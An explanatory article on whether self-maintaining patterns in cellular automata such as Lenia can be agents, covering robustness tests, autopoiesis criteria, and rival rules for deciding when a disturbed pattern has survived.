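# Measuring agency in artificial self-maintaining systems by robustness and generalisation tests

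## Self-maintaining systems and the proposal to score their agency

Artificial life is the study of life-like processes in computer simulations and other artificial media. Some of these simulations produce patterns that keep their shape, travel, and recover from damage, even though the program contains only a rule for single points on a grid. Researchers disagree about whether such a pattern can be an agent, roughly meaning a system that does things rather than merely having things happen to it. In 2024, a group centred on the French research institute INRIA proposed disturbing a pattern many times, counting how often it survives, and treating the result as a sign of how much agency it has.

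*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns in Lenia, a family of simulations in which every cell of a grid holds a value between 0 and 1. In the basic test, a compact blob of non-zero cells moves across a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 24 disk-shaped obstacles. A rule forces the blob's cells towards zero wherever a disk lies. When the blob runs into a disk, it loses the part that overlaps the disk, and the rest deforms. The missing part grows back over the following steps, and the blob moves off, often in a new direction.

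The blob has no sensors. The obstacle rule acts only where the disk is, so a disk can affect the blob only by deforming it. To isolate this effect, Hamon and colleagues paused a simulation, erased some of the blob's cells by hand and resumed it. The blob turned, regrew and moved away, so damage is enough to change its course. Orbium, the best-known pattern in Lenia, is less robust and often disintegrates when it meets the same disks. The group found its sturdier patterns through an automated search that tuned the starting pattern and 130 parameters of the rule while obstacles were already on the grid.

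### How a Lenia pattern moves

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update their states by the same local rule. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented cellular automata in the mid-twentieth century, and John Conway's Game of Life made them famous in 1970. In the Game of Life, each cell is either dead (0) or live (1) and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

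A glider is a particular arrangement of five live cells. Every four steps, the same arrangement reappears one cell further along the diagonal, until something gets in its way. The pattern moves because fixed cells switch on ahead of it and off behind it, so different cells make up the glider at different times.

Bert Chan's *Lenia* (2018) carries this idea over to cells with continuous values. Each update has three parts. For every cell, the rule first takes a weighted average $U$ of the values in a circular neighbourhood; the weights, called the kernel $K$, add up to 1 and are largest on a ring around the cell. A growth function $G$ then turns $U$ into a number between −1 and +1. Finally the rule adds a small fraction $dt$ of that number to the cell and clips the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Chan (2020), in *Lenia and Expanded Universe*, writes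 the whole update in one line, where $A$ is the grid and $K * A$ is the weighted average at every cell:

$$A^{t+dt} = \left[ A^t + dt\, G(K * A^t) \right]_0^1$$

Actual numbers make it easier to see why anything moves. For Orbium, Gupta (2026), in *Collision-based logic in Lenia and its composition boundary*, uses a neighbourhood of radius 13 cells, $dt = 0.1$, and the growth function

$$G(U) = \begin{cases} 2\left(1 - z^2/9\right)^4 - 1 & \text{if } |z| < 3 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } z = \frac{U - 0.15}{0.014}.$$

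Growth reaches its maximum of +1 when the neighbourhood average is exactly 0.15. It is positive only between about 0.133 and 0.167, and outside 0.108 to 0.192 it is −1. So a cell with value 0.5 rises to 0.6 if its surroundings average 0.15, and falls to 0.4 if they average 0.25. In empty space the average is 0 and growth is −1, but clipping keeps the cells at 0. Matter therefore builds up only where the surroundings are neither too empty nor too crowded. Orbium is shaped so that this condition holds along its leading edge and fails along its trailing edge, and the pattern advances by about 0.6 cells per step. Its total mass, the sum of its cell values, varies by no more than 2.4 per cent over 200 steps.

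The Game of Life is a special case in which cells take only the values 0 and 1 and $dt = 1$. Each of the eight neighbours has a weight of 1 and the cell itself has a weight of one half, so the weights add up to 8.5. Growth is +1 when the weighted average lies between 0.28 and 0.42, and −1 otherwise. A dead cell with three live neighbours has an average of 3/8.5, or 0.35, and comes alive. A live cell with two live neighbours has an average of 2.5/8.5, or 0.29, and survives. A live cell with four live neighbours has an average of 0.53 and dies.

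Hamon and colleagues use a richer version that adds together ten pairs of kernel and growth function and has the separate rule for obstacles, but the principle is the same. In a moving Lenia pattern, growth at the front balances decay at the back, and a disturbance can upset that balance at any time.

### Self-production, attractors and basins

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s, and in 1974 they published a computer model of it with Ricardo Uribe. An autopoietic system exists only by continually remaking itself. Its processes produce the components that carry out those processes and that separate the system from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemical reactions make both the enzymes that drive them and the membrane that holds the mixture together. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon et al.,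 2025) describes patterns in the Game of Life and Lenia as autopoietic too, though critics contest whether a simulated pattern produces itself in the required sense.

Researchers use terms from dynamical systems theory to describe how such a system copes with disturbance. A ball rolling in a bowl with a little friction illustrates these terms. The system's state is the ball's position and velocity. Left alone, the ball comes to rest at the bottom, and that resting state is the attractor, the lasting pattern of behaviour to which the dynamics lead. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the ball ends up there. If the system is defined as the ball in the bowl, it ceases to exist once the ball goes over the rim. Its viability set, the set of states in which the system continues to exist, therefore contains every state with the ball inside the rim.

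A state can be in the viability set but outside the basin. For example, a ball just below the rim of the bowl and moving outwards fast is still in the bowl, but it is about to leave. Similarly, a damaged Lenia pattern can still be a recognisable blob a hundred steps before it vanishes. A test that stopped too early would count it as a survivor.

For Lenia, the bowl should have a circular trough instead of a single low point. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that the attractor of a moving pattern is a whole family of states. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid and in every direction, so a pattern can change its position and heading and still have the same form. A ball knocked out of the trough rolls back into it, but perhaps at a different place along the circle. Similarly, the blob that meets a disk recovers its form but not its old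 heading. If the collision pushes the blob out of the basin altogether, it vanishes, grows without limit, or settles into some other form.

A full map of the basin would show every disturbance that a pattern can survive. Maturana and Varela call this set the cognitive domain. No one can draw the full map for Lenia, because it has tens of thousands of cells, each with a continuous value. The practical alternative is to sample some disturbances and record the fraction that the pattern survives, which is its robustness score.

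### Two places to start from

The idea that surviving disturbances has something to do with agency comes from enactivism, here the view that cognition and agency grow out of a living system's activity of producing and maintaining itself. Much of artificial intelligence starts instead with a ready-made agent. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the designer gives the agent a fixed body, fixed sensors and fixed actuators (the parts that act on the world, such as motors), and usually a goal. Researchers then ask how well the agent copes with tasks it has not met before. They don't usually ask what makes it an agent, or where it stops and its environment begins, because the designer has already decided.

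Enactivists think that this leaves out what most needs explaining. A bacterium has a boundary because its own chemistry keeps building one. Things can go well or badly for it because it will fall apart if its activity fails, whether or not an observer has assigned it a goal. On this view, without self-maintenance there is no one for whom anything could count as success. This does not make self-maintenance sufficient. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, the *Science Advances* version of their work, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a further requirement from the enactivist literature, that the system must also regulate its exchange with the environment asymmetrically, so that the regulation comes from its side.

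The group aims to combine the two traditions. It takes its subject matter from enactivism (patterns with no body, sensor or goal built in) and its method from machine learning, where researchers normally measure ability with a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks. The group replaces the task score with survival because a Lenia pattern that fails may no longer exist, unlike a robot that fails a navigation task.

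### The wording of the proposal

Hamon and colleagues argue in both versions, in nearly the same words, that the tests can serve as a baseline for judging the "generalization capabilities (and hence the degree of agency)" of the self-producing systems that enactivists study. They compare this to how AI benchmarks evaluate agents with a ready-made body. Generalisation here means surviving conditions that were absent during the search, such as faster obstacles, noisy updates or a change of scale.

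Much of the argument depends on the inference marked by "hence". In the preprint, Hamon and colleagues introduce the tests by saying that agency is "closely tied" to an organism's ability to maintain its organisation when it meets novel circumstances, which could support the inference. If the tests measure this ability, they seem to measure degree of agency too. But two things can be closely tied without one being a measure of the other. Height is closely tied to age in children, yet being tall for an eight-year-old doesn't make a child any older. The *Science Advances* article drops the premise from that passage but keeps the "hence".

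Other changes between the two versions are more than cosmetic.

| | Hamon and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Hamon and colleagues, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that decides whether a pattern has survived | "empirical agency filter" | "empirical stable soliton filter" |
| Name for a pattern that passes it | an "agent" | a stable soliton (a compact pattern that holds together) |
| Sensorimotor agent | a moving "agent" with a robustness score above 0.95 | a system that forms its own body, maintains its individuality and behaves functionally; in practice, a moving stable soliton with a score of at least 0.95 |
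| Stated limits | several analyses are "empirical estimations or subjective" | the tests are "specific to the proposed system" |
| Step from generalisation to agency | "and hence the degree of agency" | the same |

In the preprint, a pattern survives a test if it is "still an agent" at the end, so the link between survival and agency is true by definition. The article uses better terms. Survival means only that a compact, stable pattern remains, and a pattern is called an "agent" only if it also moves and has a high robustness score. However, the methods section still refers to an "empirical agency test". The article also adds a discussion of agency as a continuum instead of a yes-or-no property, which it needs in order to describe degrees of agency.

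In a caveat in the preprint's appendix, Hamon and colleagues call the tests a "proxy measure of agency/stability" and, in the same sentence, say that the tests present "what we consider in this paper as agency". These claims differ because a proxy can be wrong about what it stands in for, which is not true of a stipulated definition. Their example concerns only the measurement of stability, since no finite run can establish that a pattern would be stable forever. The main text adds that nobody can try every possible disturbance. More computing time would narrow both gaps, but it would not help establish that a stable pattern is an agent.

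### Whether, how much, and how well

The proposal conflates whether a system is an agent, how much of an agent it is, and how well it survives, though these questions can have different answers. A robustness score directly measures only how well the system survives, and always relative to the disturbances the experimenter chose and the rule for what counts as survival.

Robustness and agency do not always go together. A ball in a deep bowl returns to the bottom after almost any push, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. A fish on a riverbank will die within minutes, yet it is an agent until then. A tortoise that withdraws into its shell and a crow that flies away might survive the same share of attacks, but showing that they have the same degree of agency would take a further argument.

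The 0.95 threshold shows how easily robustness can be confused with agency. The basic obstacle test consists of 50 runs, so by the article's definition a moving pattern that survives 48 of them is a sensorimotor agent, and one that survives 47 is not. This is harmless as a convenient label for the sturdier patterns. It would be an odd way to decide whether something is an agent, particularly for researchers who take agency to be a continuum, because the two patterns differ by only one run. An enactivist would want to know whether each pattern's processes really produce it, and whether it has what the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the capacity to detect and counter its own drift towards the edge of the viability set.

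## Checking that the system produces and maintains itself

Before treating a robustness score as a measure of self-maintenance, researchers have to check that the pattern consists of processes that keep producing one another. This is difficult because they disagree about what counts as producing something inside a computer.

### Six questions and a simulated cell

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, accompanied their computer model with a key of six questions, which an observer asks in order, stopping at the first "no". In paraphrase:

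1. Does the system have a boundary that an observer can identify?
2. Does it have components that an observer can describe?
3. Do the properties of the components determine how they interact and change?
4. Do the boundary components form the boundary through their own interactions, so that the observer is not simply drawing a line around something?
5. Do the system's components produce the boundary components, whether out of older components or out of material that comes in from outside?
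6. Do they also produce all the other components? The key makes an exception for a permanent component that the production of the others cannot do without.

If every answer is "yes", the system is autopoietic in the space where its components exist. This space need not be physical.

The model is a grid with three kinds of particle. Substrate particles are plentiful and drift around the grid. A catalyst turns two neighbouring substrate particles into one link. Links bond to one another in chains, and any link can decay at random back into two substrate particles. Sometimes a chain closes into a ring, forming a membrane around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but links and the catalyst cannot, so the catalyst keeps making links inside it from the substrate that drifts in. When a link in the membrane decays, a loose link can drift into the gap and bond there.

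Without the membrane, the loose links would drift away and could not repair anything. The membrane would decay without the catalyst, because no new links would form. Nothing produces the catalyst, but the exception in question 6 allows this.

### Beer's case for the glider

Randall Beer's (2004) *Autopoiesis and Cognition in the Game of Life* is the most detailed attempt to find the same organisation in a much simpler object, a glider. Beer treats the rule of the Game of Life as the physics of a small universe and works out the chemistry that follows from it. A component is a state, live or dead, at a particular place. A process is a three-by-three block of such states together with the state that the rule gives the central cell at the next step. A process is production if it brings a dead cell to life, destruction if it kills a live one, and maintenance if it leaves a live or dead cell as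 it was. At every step of an undisturbed glider, the rule brings two cells to life, kills two and keeps three alive.

Beer's glider consists of five live cells and the 17 dead cells that touch them, which form its boundary. The next state of a live cell depends only on these 22 cells, so anything outside must act on the boundary before it can affect the live cells.

The state that one process produces is an input to nine processes at the next step, one centred on the same cell and eight centred on its neighbours. Following these links shows whether the processes form a loop. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the whole network for a glider in any surroundings that it can survive. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of the processes, 32 feed into no others and correspond to "waste"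 that the glider sheds as it moves. The other 320 form a closed network. Beer and colleagues used the network to recover the glider's 16 possible configurations (two shapes, each with a mirror image, in four orientations) and to work out which disturbances it can survive.

Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, reduces the criteria to two: self-production and a self-made boundary. He writes that gliders satisfy "an interpretation" of these conditions. The table applies the original six questions to the simulated cell, the glider and a Lenia pattern, with difficulties beginning at question 4.

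| Question | Simulated cell of 1974 | Glider | Lenia pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiable boundary | Ring of bonded links | Dead cells that touch a live one | Edge where cell values fall to zero |
| 2. Describable components | Links, catalyst, substrate inside the ring | Live and dead states at particular places | Cell values at particular places |
| 3. Properties determine interactions | Yes, through rules for fusing, bonding and decay | Yes, through the rule for birth and survival | Yes, through kernels and growth functions |
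| 4. Boundary forms itself | Yes, links bond to links | Doubtful, since dead cells do not bond | Arguable, since the pattern's own mass determines where growth turns negative |
| 5. System produces the boundary | Yes, the catalyst makes the links | Only if staying dead counts as a product | Only if a rise in a cell's value counts as production |
| 6. System produces the rest | Yes, apart from the catalyst | Only if coming alive counts as production | Same condition as for question 5 |

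### What counts as production

The rule of the Game of Life only switches the grid's cells on and off, and never creates or destroys them. A glider might therefore be like text scrolling across an electronic sign, where the letters move but nothing makes or moves the bulbs.

Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, give a theoretical basis for this doubt. They distinguish systems whose temporary components turn into one another from systems whose fixed components change state. They argue that autopoiesis requires the first kind and can occur only in domains where things transform as molecules do. When a cell in the body digests sugar, the sugar becomes other molecules, whereas a grid cell that dies stays in place and its value changes to 0.

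Beer's definitions offer an answer to this objection, in which the component is the live state at a grid cell rather than the cell itself, and live states do come and go. The 1974 model, the original example of computational autopoiesis, also runs on a grid, and the computer makes a "link" by overwriting the labels of some grid sites. If changing what a fixed site contains can never be production, that model isn't autopoietic either, which the objection's supporters may not want to accept.

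In the 1974 model, each link forms from two substrate particles and releases them when it decays. By contrast, live cells in the Game of Life and matter in Lenia come from nothing and leave nothing behind. Flow-Lenia, Plantec and colleagues' variant of Lenia, moves a fixed quantity of matter around instead of creating it. But when it has several kinds of matter, the total of each kind stays fixed, so no reaction can turn one kind into another.

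The glider meets the boundary criterion less well than the production criterion. Deleting the catalyst from the 1974 cell makes the membrane decay, so the membrane depended on what was inside it. If the five live cells of an isolated glider are deleted, the 17 dead cells around them stay dead, as they would have if no glider had ever been there. Most of the glider's boundary is empty space, although at each step its arrangement has just killed two cells, and one could say that it produced that part of its edge.

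A network can close even when nothing in it changes. In *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, Gaul (2024) applied Beer's method to blocks, which are squares of live cells that never change. Gaul used a six-by-six block in a relative of the Game of Life with larger neighbourhoods (11 by 11 cells), but the two-by-two block in the Game of Life shows the same thing. Each of its live cells has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has enough live neighbours to be born. Every process is maintenance, and each depends on the others, so the network closes. If maintenance counts as production, the block counts as producing itself even though it is static. The check should therefore also require turnover, meaning that production and destruction both occur within the closed network, as they do in the glider but not in the block.

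### Running the check on a Lenia pattern

Listing every process is feasible for the glider because each cell has only nine inputs, all of them 0 or 1. In Orbium's rule, each cell depends on a disc of roughly 530 cells with continuous values. Gaul estimates that the number of forms a block can take while remaining a block grows exponentially with the area of the neighbourhood. In continuous space, single points have no effect because the rule depends only on averages over areas, so his analysis has to treat whole regions as components. His continuous-space model is still one step simpler than Lenia, because its cells have only two values.

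A tester can still look for turnover and mutual dependence. Turnover is easy to find in a moving pattern. A blob 24 cells wide that advances 0.6 cells per step occupies an entirely new set of cells after 40 steps, so growth must have built all of it during those steps. To check for mutual dependence, a tester can erase part of the pattern and see whether the rest rebuilds it. Hamon and colleagues saw a blob regrow after they erased part of it, which is fairly direct evidence that one part of the pattern produces another. Repeating the erasure at many places would show which parts can replace which others, and how small a remnant can rebuild the whole.

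A sturdy Lenia pattern would probably pass this check if growth counts as production, but it fails if production means turning one thing into another. More experiments that cut into the pattern would not resolve this disagreement about what production means.

### Gliders that need a coarse simulation

Lenia also raises the problem of identifying what keeps the pattern going. The step size $dt$ looks like a technical setting, because in most simulations of continuous processes smaller steps give a more accurate result but require more computing. For example, a simulated planet that spirals out of its orbit at large steps will stay in orbit at small ones.

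Some Lenia patterns can fail at a fine discretisation and recover at a coarser one. Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, varied the step size, the neighbourhood radius in cells and the numerical precision for gliders in several families of automata. A run ended when the pattern's total mass differed by about 30 per cent from its starting value. Of five Lenia gliders, three did this, while Orbium and one other behaved as expected. One of the three, *Scutium gravidus*, unsurprisingly fell apart at step sizes near 0.99, but also did so between roughly 0.1 and 0.2. About half of all the gliders Davis tested showed some effect of this kind. He calls them "non-Platonic" because they do not approximate any ideal continuous pattern.

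One suspect was Lenia's clipping of cell values. Asymptotic Lenia is a variant that does without it. Each cell moves towards a target value $T$, which depends on its neighbourhood:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t} = T(K * A) - A$$

The suspicion was at best partly correct. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, found a glider in this variant that persists for 100 steps at a step size of 0.2 but disappears sooner at 0.17 and at 0.26.

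Other gliders in the same variant do seem to have a continuous counterpart. Kojima, Yevenko and Ikegami (2025), in *The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia*, worked out what a pattern $u$ must satisfy to travel at velocity $\mathbf{v}$ without changing shape:

$$u - \mathbf{v} \cdot \nabla u - T(K * u) = 0$$

Starting from a smooth round blob, they adjusted the pattern and its velocity by computer until the total squared error in this equation fell to about $10^{-5}$. The result closely matched a known glider. But the equation does not guarantee stability, and some of the faster gliders that Kojima and colleagues designed with it eventually fell apart.

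A non-Platonic glider may still maintain itself, even though it needs a particular step size. The Game of Life glider also exists only at one step size, and living cells depend on particular physical constants. If the step size is part of the physics of the pattern's universe, this dependence is no reason to doubt that the pattern maintains itself. However, the system should be described as a pattern under a given rule, step size, resolution and precision, because that is what passed the check. A claim about the pattern in general needs evidence from other settings.

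### Whether a program can be autopoietic at all

So far the doubts have concerned particular patterns. Juan-Carlos Letelier, Gonzalo Marín and Jorge Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, argued for something much stronger, that no computer can simulate an autopoietic system. Their argument rests on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who modelled metabolism as functions that make other functions. Write $f$ for the machinery that turns nutrients $a$ into products $b$. Since $f$ wears out, something, $\Phi$, has to rebuild it from the products. Then something else, $\beta$, has to rebuild $\Phi$:

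$$f(a) = b, \qquad \Phi(b) = f, \qquad \beta(f) = \Phi$$

To stop the list going on forever, Rosen argued that under certain conditions $b$ can do the job of $\beta$. The system then produces everything in it that makes something else. But each item now depends on the others, and Rosen concluded that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate this loop. Letelier and his co-authors argued that autopoietic systems are a subset of Rosen's systems, so the result applies to them too. If they are right, neither the 1974 program nor any Lenia grid contains an autopoietic system.

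The weak point in Rosen's argument is the step from "circular" to "not computable", because programmers often write circular definitions, such as a function that calls itself. In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart (2009) expressed Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take functions as inputs, and argued that the loop is computable.

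Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025), in *Strange (mental) machines*, give a more general reply. They argue that if an organism responds consistently to its circumstances, some mechanism must link its circumstances to its responses, and that a Turing machine can in principle compute whatever a mechanism does. But consistency alone does not guarantee computability, because there are well-defined functions that no Turing machine can compute. They also have to assume that nature contains no such functions, which is plausible but is exactly what Rosen's followers deny.

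Beer's network is harder for the 2003 argument to explain, because its 320 processes form a loop and run on an ordinary computer. A defender of the argument has to say that the loop is the wrong kind, and the obvious reason to give is that switching cells on and off is not real production. That returns the dispute to where Bich and Arnellos left it.

Another objection is that computers can simulate autopoiesis, but the simulation is not itself autopoietic. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, discuss a version from Alvaro Moreno's group in San Sebastián. It holds that molecules react because of what they are made of, whereas simulated building blocks are inert and do only what a programmer has arranged. The simulated blocks also don't need a supply of energy to stay organised. On this view, only something like real chemistry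 can produce the basic autonomy of an organism.

Froese and Di Paolo accept this for metabolism but reply that metabolism may not be the only case. The activity of a nervous system might also sustain itself as a unit, with patterns of activity rather than molecules as its components. They add that a model can be useful without having the property it models, and that even its failure can be informative. Their own simulation did not meet all the criteria.

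Beer reports Maturana and Varela's view that a living system is an autopoietic system in the physical world, so a glider could be autopoietic in its own space without being alive. Whether it could also be an agent there depends on whether simulating agency produces real agency, as a simulated calculator really adds, or only a model of it, as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. People who hold the second view will regard every test on Lenia as a test of a model of agency, however well the pattern does.

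### Two machines built around language models

Two systems from 2026 show what the check can do outside cellular automata. Both maintain a good deal of themselves, and neither passes.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each consists of a language model surrounded by programs for memory, perception and evaluation. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent reads files that describe who it is and how it should act, and it rewrites these files as it runs. Every call costs money from a fixed monthly budget, and running out counts as death. After ten weeks, one agent, sami, had built a memory network of 2,690 connected items.

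The agents maintain their memories and self-descriptions, but they do not produce the language model. The researchers also opened the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. Early on, sami woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, though the agents later gained control of it.

No process in an OpenLife agent makes a boundary like the membrane of the 1974 simulated cell, which is built from the products of the catalyst inside it. The researchers decided which files and accounts belong to which agent, and they wrote the rule that makes an empty budget fatal. OpenLife therefore fails at question 4. A defender could compare the language model to the catalyst, since nothing in the simulated cell produces the catalyst either. The comparison has some merit, but it does not change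 the result on question 4. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life.

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a machine, also called Dalek, that comes closer to producing itself. It follows John von Neumann's 1948 design for a self-reproducing automaton. A constructor builds a new machine from a written description, a copier duplicates the description, and a controller runs the two in order. Xie adds a language model and a compiler, which write new parts and check them before they enter the description. The machine can rebuild its own working parts this way, including the runtime, which is the program that enforces its internal rules.

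Xie also requires every mechanism on which a claim depends to belong to the machine or appear on a declared list of what the host computer supplies. The host supplies execution, storage and networking. The language model runs remotely, so Dalek rebuilds the program that calls the model but not the model itself. Dalek's boundary covers only messages and changes to its own make-up, so when a component reads a file directly, that is not part of the machine's history. Dalek can produce a successor with new parts, but its stored text does not need constant replacement as a cell's membrane does, so Dalek would not fall apart if it stopped working.

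### How the check goes wrong

Hidden help from outside the system is the easiest failure to miss. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the 1974 model in 1997, they found that the original program contained a rule, missing from the published description, that stopped loose links from bonding to one another near the membrane. Without that rule, the loose links clumped together and could not repair the membrane. Researchers can detect such help by changing something that supposedly lies outside the system. For Lenia, they can rerun the pattern with a smaller time step, a finer grid and a different numerical precision. For a system like OpenLife, they can withdraw the human repairs.

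A criterion can also be so loose that nearly everything passes. Running the same analysis on a still block as on the pattern of interest tests for this. If the block passes, the analysis has detected stability, not self-production. A filter that accepts any compact, stable pattern has this weakness, so a Lenia blob that passes Hamon and colleagues' filter must still be checked against questions 4 to 6.

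Experimenters sometimes draw a system's boundary without noticing. Suppose a blob sheds a faint fragment that drifts alongside it. Someone who counts every non-zero cell may include the fragment in the system, while someone who ignores values below 0.1 may leave it out. Gaul meets the same difficulty with blocks, where the set of acceptable forms depends partly on how long the observer will wait for a disturbed block to recover. If the verdict changes with the threshold, the boundary is a product of the measurement.

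Two people may agree on the value of every cell at every step of a Lenia simulation and still disagree about whether the pattern produces itself, because they mean different things by "produce". Rerunning the simulation won't settle the disagreement, so a tester can only say which meaning is in use. Turnover and cutting experiments can support the claim that the pattern continually rebuilds its own arrangement of cell values, but the claim that it makes its own components, as a living cell does, needs an argument that no Lenia simulation can supply.

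## Defining when the system has survived

Once testers have defined the system, they must decide what counts as its survival. A collision can leave a Lenia pattern smaller, turned around or changed into something else, and a robustness score depends on which of these outcomes count as survival. Two research groups have published rules for survival that classify some fairly common outcomes differently.

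### A test of mass and compactness

Hamon and colleagues needed a rule that a computer could apply to more than 100,000 unfamiliar combinations of starting pattern and parameters. Their "empirical agency test" therefore doesn't look for any particular shape. It begins with a quick run of 500 steps, which weeds out anything whose total mass ends at 0 or at 6,400 and above. The remaining patterns go on to a run of 2,000 steps, forty times as long as the runs in the search, and must meet three conditions:

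- The final mass is above 0 and below 6,400, which is about 10 per cent of what the grid could hold.
- The average mass over the first 500 steps and the average over the last 500 differ by no more than a factor of two.
- The pattern forms a single entity. It fails if it contains two blobs too far apart to influence each other, meaning that the gap is at least as wide as the reach of the largest kernel.

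A separate test for movement requires the pattern's centre of mass to get more than 100 cells from its starting position at some point in the first 1,000 steps. A pattern that keeps circling within a smaller area fails.

Hamon and colleagues score robustness by applying the same three conditions to each run with obstacles. They don't repeat the movement test, so a pattern that stops moving after a collision still counts as a survivor, although they measure its speed separately. When the disturbance is random noise in the updates, they switch the noise off at step 1,900 to give the pattern 100 steps to recover before the run ends.

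Hamon and colleagues call the mass limits in the quick run "arbitrary" and deliberately loose. That is reasonable for filtering out obvious failures, but less suitable for deciding whether a particular pattern has survived, because the test only compares the run with itself at two different times and never compares the final pattern with the original.

Whether a pattern passes this test can depend on when it changed, which has nothing to do with whether it is still the same pattern. Suppose a pattern of mass 100 turns into a different stable pattern of mass 300. If the change happens at step 1,000, the early average is 100 and the late average is 300, so the pattern fails. If it happens at step 100, the early average is already 260, so the pattern passes. If it happens at step 1,800, the late average is only 180, so the pattern also passes.

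### A test of resemblance

Cool and colleagues compare the disturbed pattern with its original form. They studied four moving patterns, including Orbium, and disturbed them by hiding regions of the grid, so that nearby cells computed their neighbourhood averages without those regions. To decide whether a pattern had recovered, they needed a measure of resemblance that ignored its position and heading.

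Their solution is to throw away the arrangement of the cells altogether. They list all the non-zero cell values on the grid from largest to smallest, then cut the list or fill it up with zeros so that every list has the same length $m$. They call this list the pattern's profile. The distance between two profiles $a$ and $b$ is the average difference between entries at the same place in the list:

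$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - b_i|$$

This is a case of the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far the values in one collection would have to move to match those in another.

To set a standard for the comparison, Cool and colleagues took 5,400 snapshots of each pattern from undisturbed runs at 90 different headings. The typical profile consists of the median of the largest values across the snapshots, the median of the second-largest values, and so on. Even an undisturbed pattern differs slightly from this profile, partly because a shape on a square grid looks slightly different at each angle. The largest distance from the profile among the snapshots, $d_{\max}$, therefore sets the edge of the pattern's "neighbourhood", the range of forms that count as the same pattern.

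A disturbance has three possible outcomes. The pattern has recovered if its average distance from the typical profile over five consecutive steps is below $d_{\max}$. It is dead if its total mass falls below 0.01 at any step. Everything else is "not recovered", which covers both explosion (growth without limit) and metamorphosis (a change into another form).

Suppose a pattern has the typical profile (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0) and $d_{\max}$ is 0.03. Damage changes the profile to (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The differences are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so the distance is their mean, 0.4/5 = 0.08. Over the next four steps the pattern regrows and the distance falls to 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The average over these five steps is 0.04, which is still above $d_{\max}$. If the distance at the following step is 0.01, the average over the latest five steps is 0.026, which is below $d_{\max}$, so the pattern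 has recovered.

The neighbourhood comes from the pattern's own variation, so it is less arbitrary than a fixed mass limit. But because $d_{\max}$ is a maximum, a single unusual snapshot can widen the neighbourhood. The rule also suits patterns whose form hardly changes, and Cool and colleagues chose four that do not oscillate. A pattern that swelled and shrank regularly would have a wide neighbourhood, and serious damage might fall inside it.

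### Transformation, division and rearrangement

The two rules give the same result when a pattern vanishes or fills the grid, but different results when something stable remains that isn't obviously the original pattern.

| After the disturbance, the pattern | Hamon and colleagues' rule | Cool and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Settles into another compact, stable form | Survives, if its mass stays within the limits | Not recovered, unless the profiles are similar |
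| Changes form, then changes back | Survives, if its mass stays within the limits | Recovered |
| Splits into two copies that move far apart | Fails | Not recovered |
| Splits into two copies that stay close | Survives, if its mass stays within the limits | Not recovered |
| Keeps its cell values but in another arrangement | Survives, if it stays compact | Recovered, if the values last five steps |

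In Lenia, a pattern can change into a different form and persist. One of Cool and colleagues' patterns, K4s, sometimes turns into a distinct oscillating structure when it meets a hidden region head-on, then changes back and travels the other way. Their rule classes K4s as recovered once it has its old form back. If it stayed in the oscillating form, it would count as not recovered, however long it lasted. By that standard, a caterpillar doesn't survive becoming a butterfly. It does survive under Hamon and colleagues' rule, but that rule would also count a change into a compact, stable form unrelated to the original as survival.

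Both rules handle division poorly. If the invented pattern above splits into two perfect copies, every value appears twice and the five largest are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The distance from the typical profile is then 0.28, more than nine times $d_{\max}$, so two healthy patterns score worse than one damaged pattern. The copies pass Hamon and colleagues' connectivity check while each stays within reach of the other's kernels, which can extend up to 40 cells, but fail it if they separate widely. This matters especially for Hamon and colleagues' patterns, because they saw some pairs attract each other and travel together, and some collisions produce a third pattern, which they describe as a form of reproduction.

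The resemblance test alone can't detect rearrangement, because sorting the values discards their positions. A mirror image has the same profile as the original, which is probably harmless, but so does a scatter of the same values across the grid. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that different grids can have the same profile, but report that the distance reliably separates the outcomes they care about. This makes sense because scrambled cells seldom keep their values for five steps under Lenia's rule. A tester who needs more certainty could rotate and shift the recovered pattern until it best matches the original, then compare the two cell by cell.

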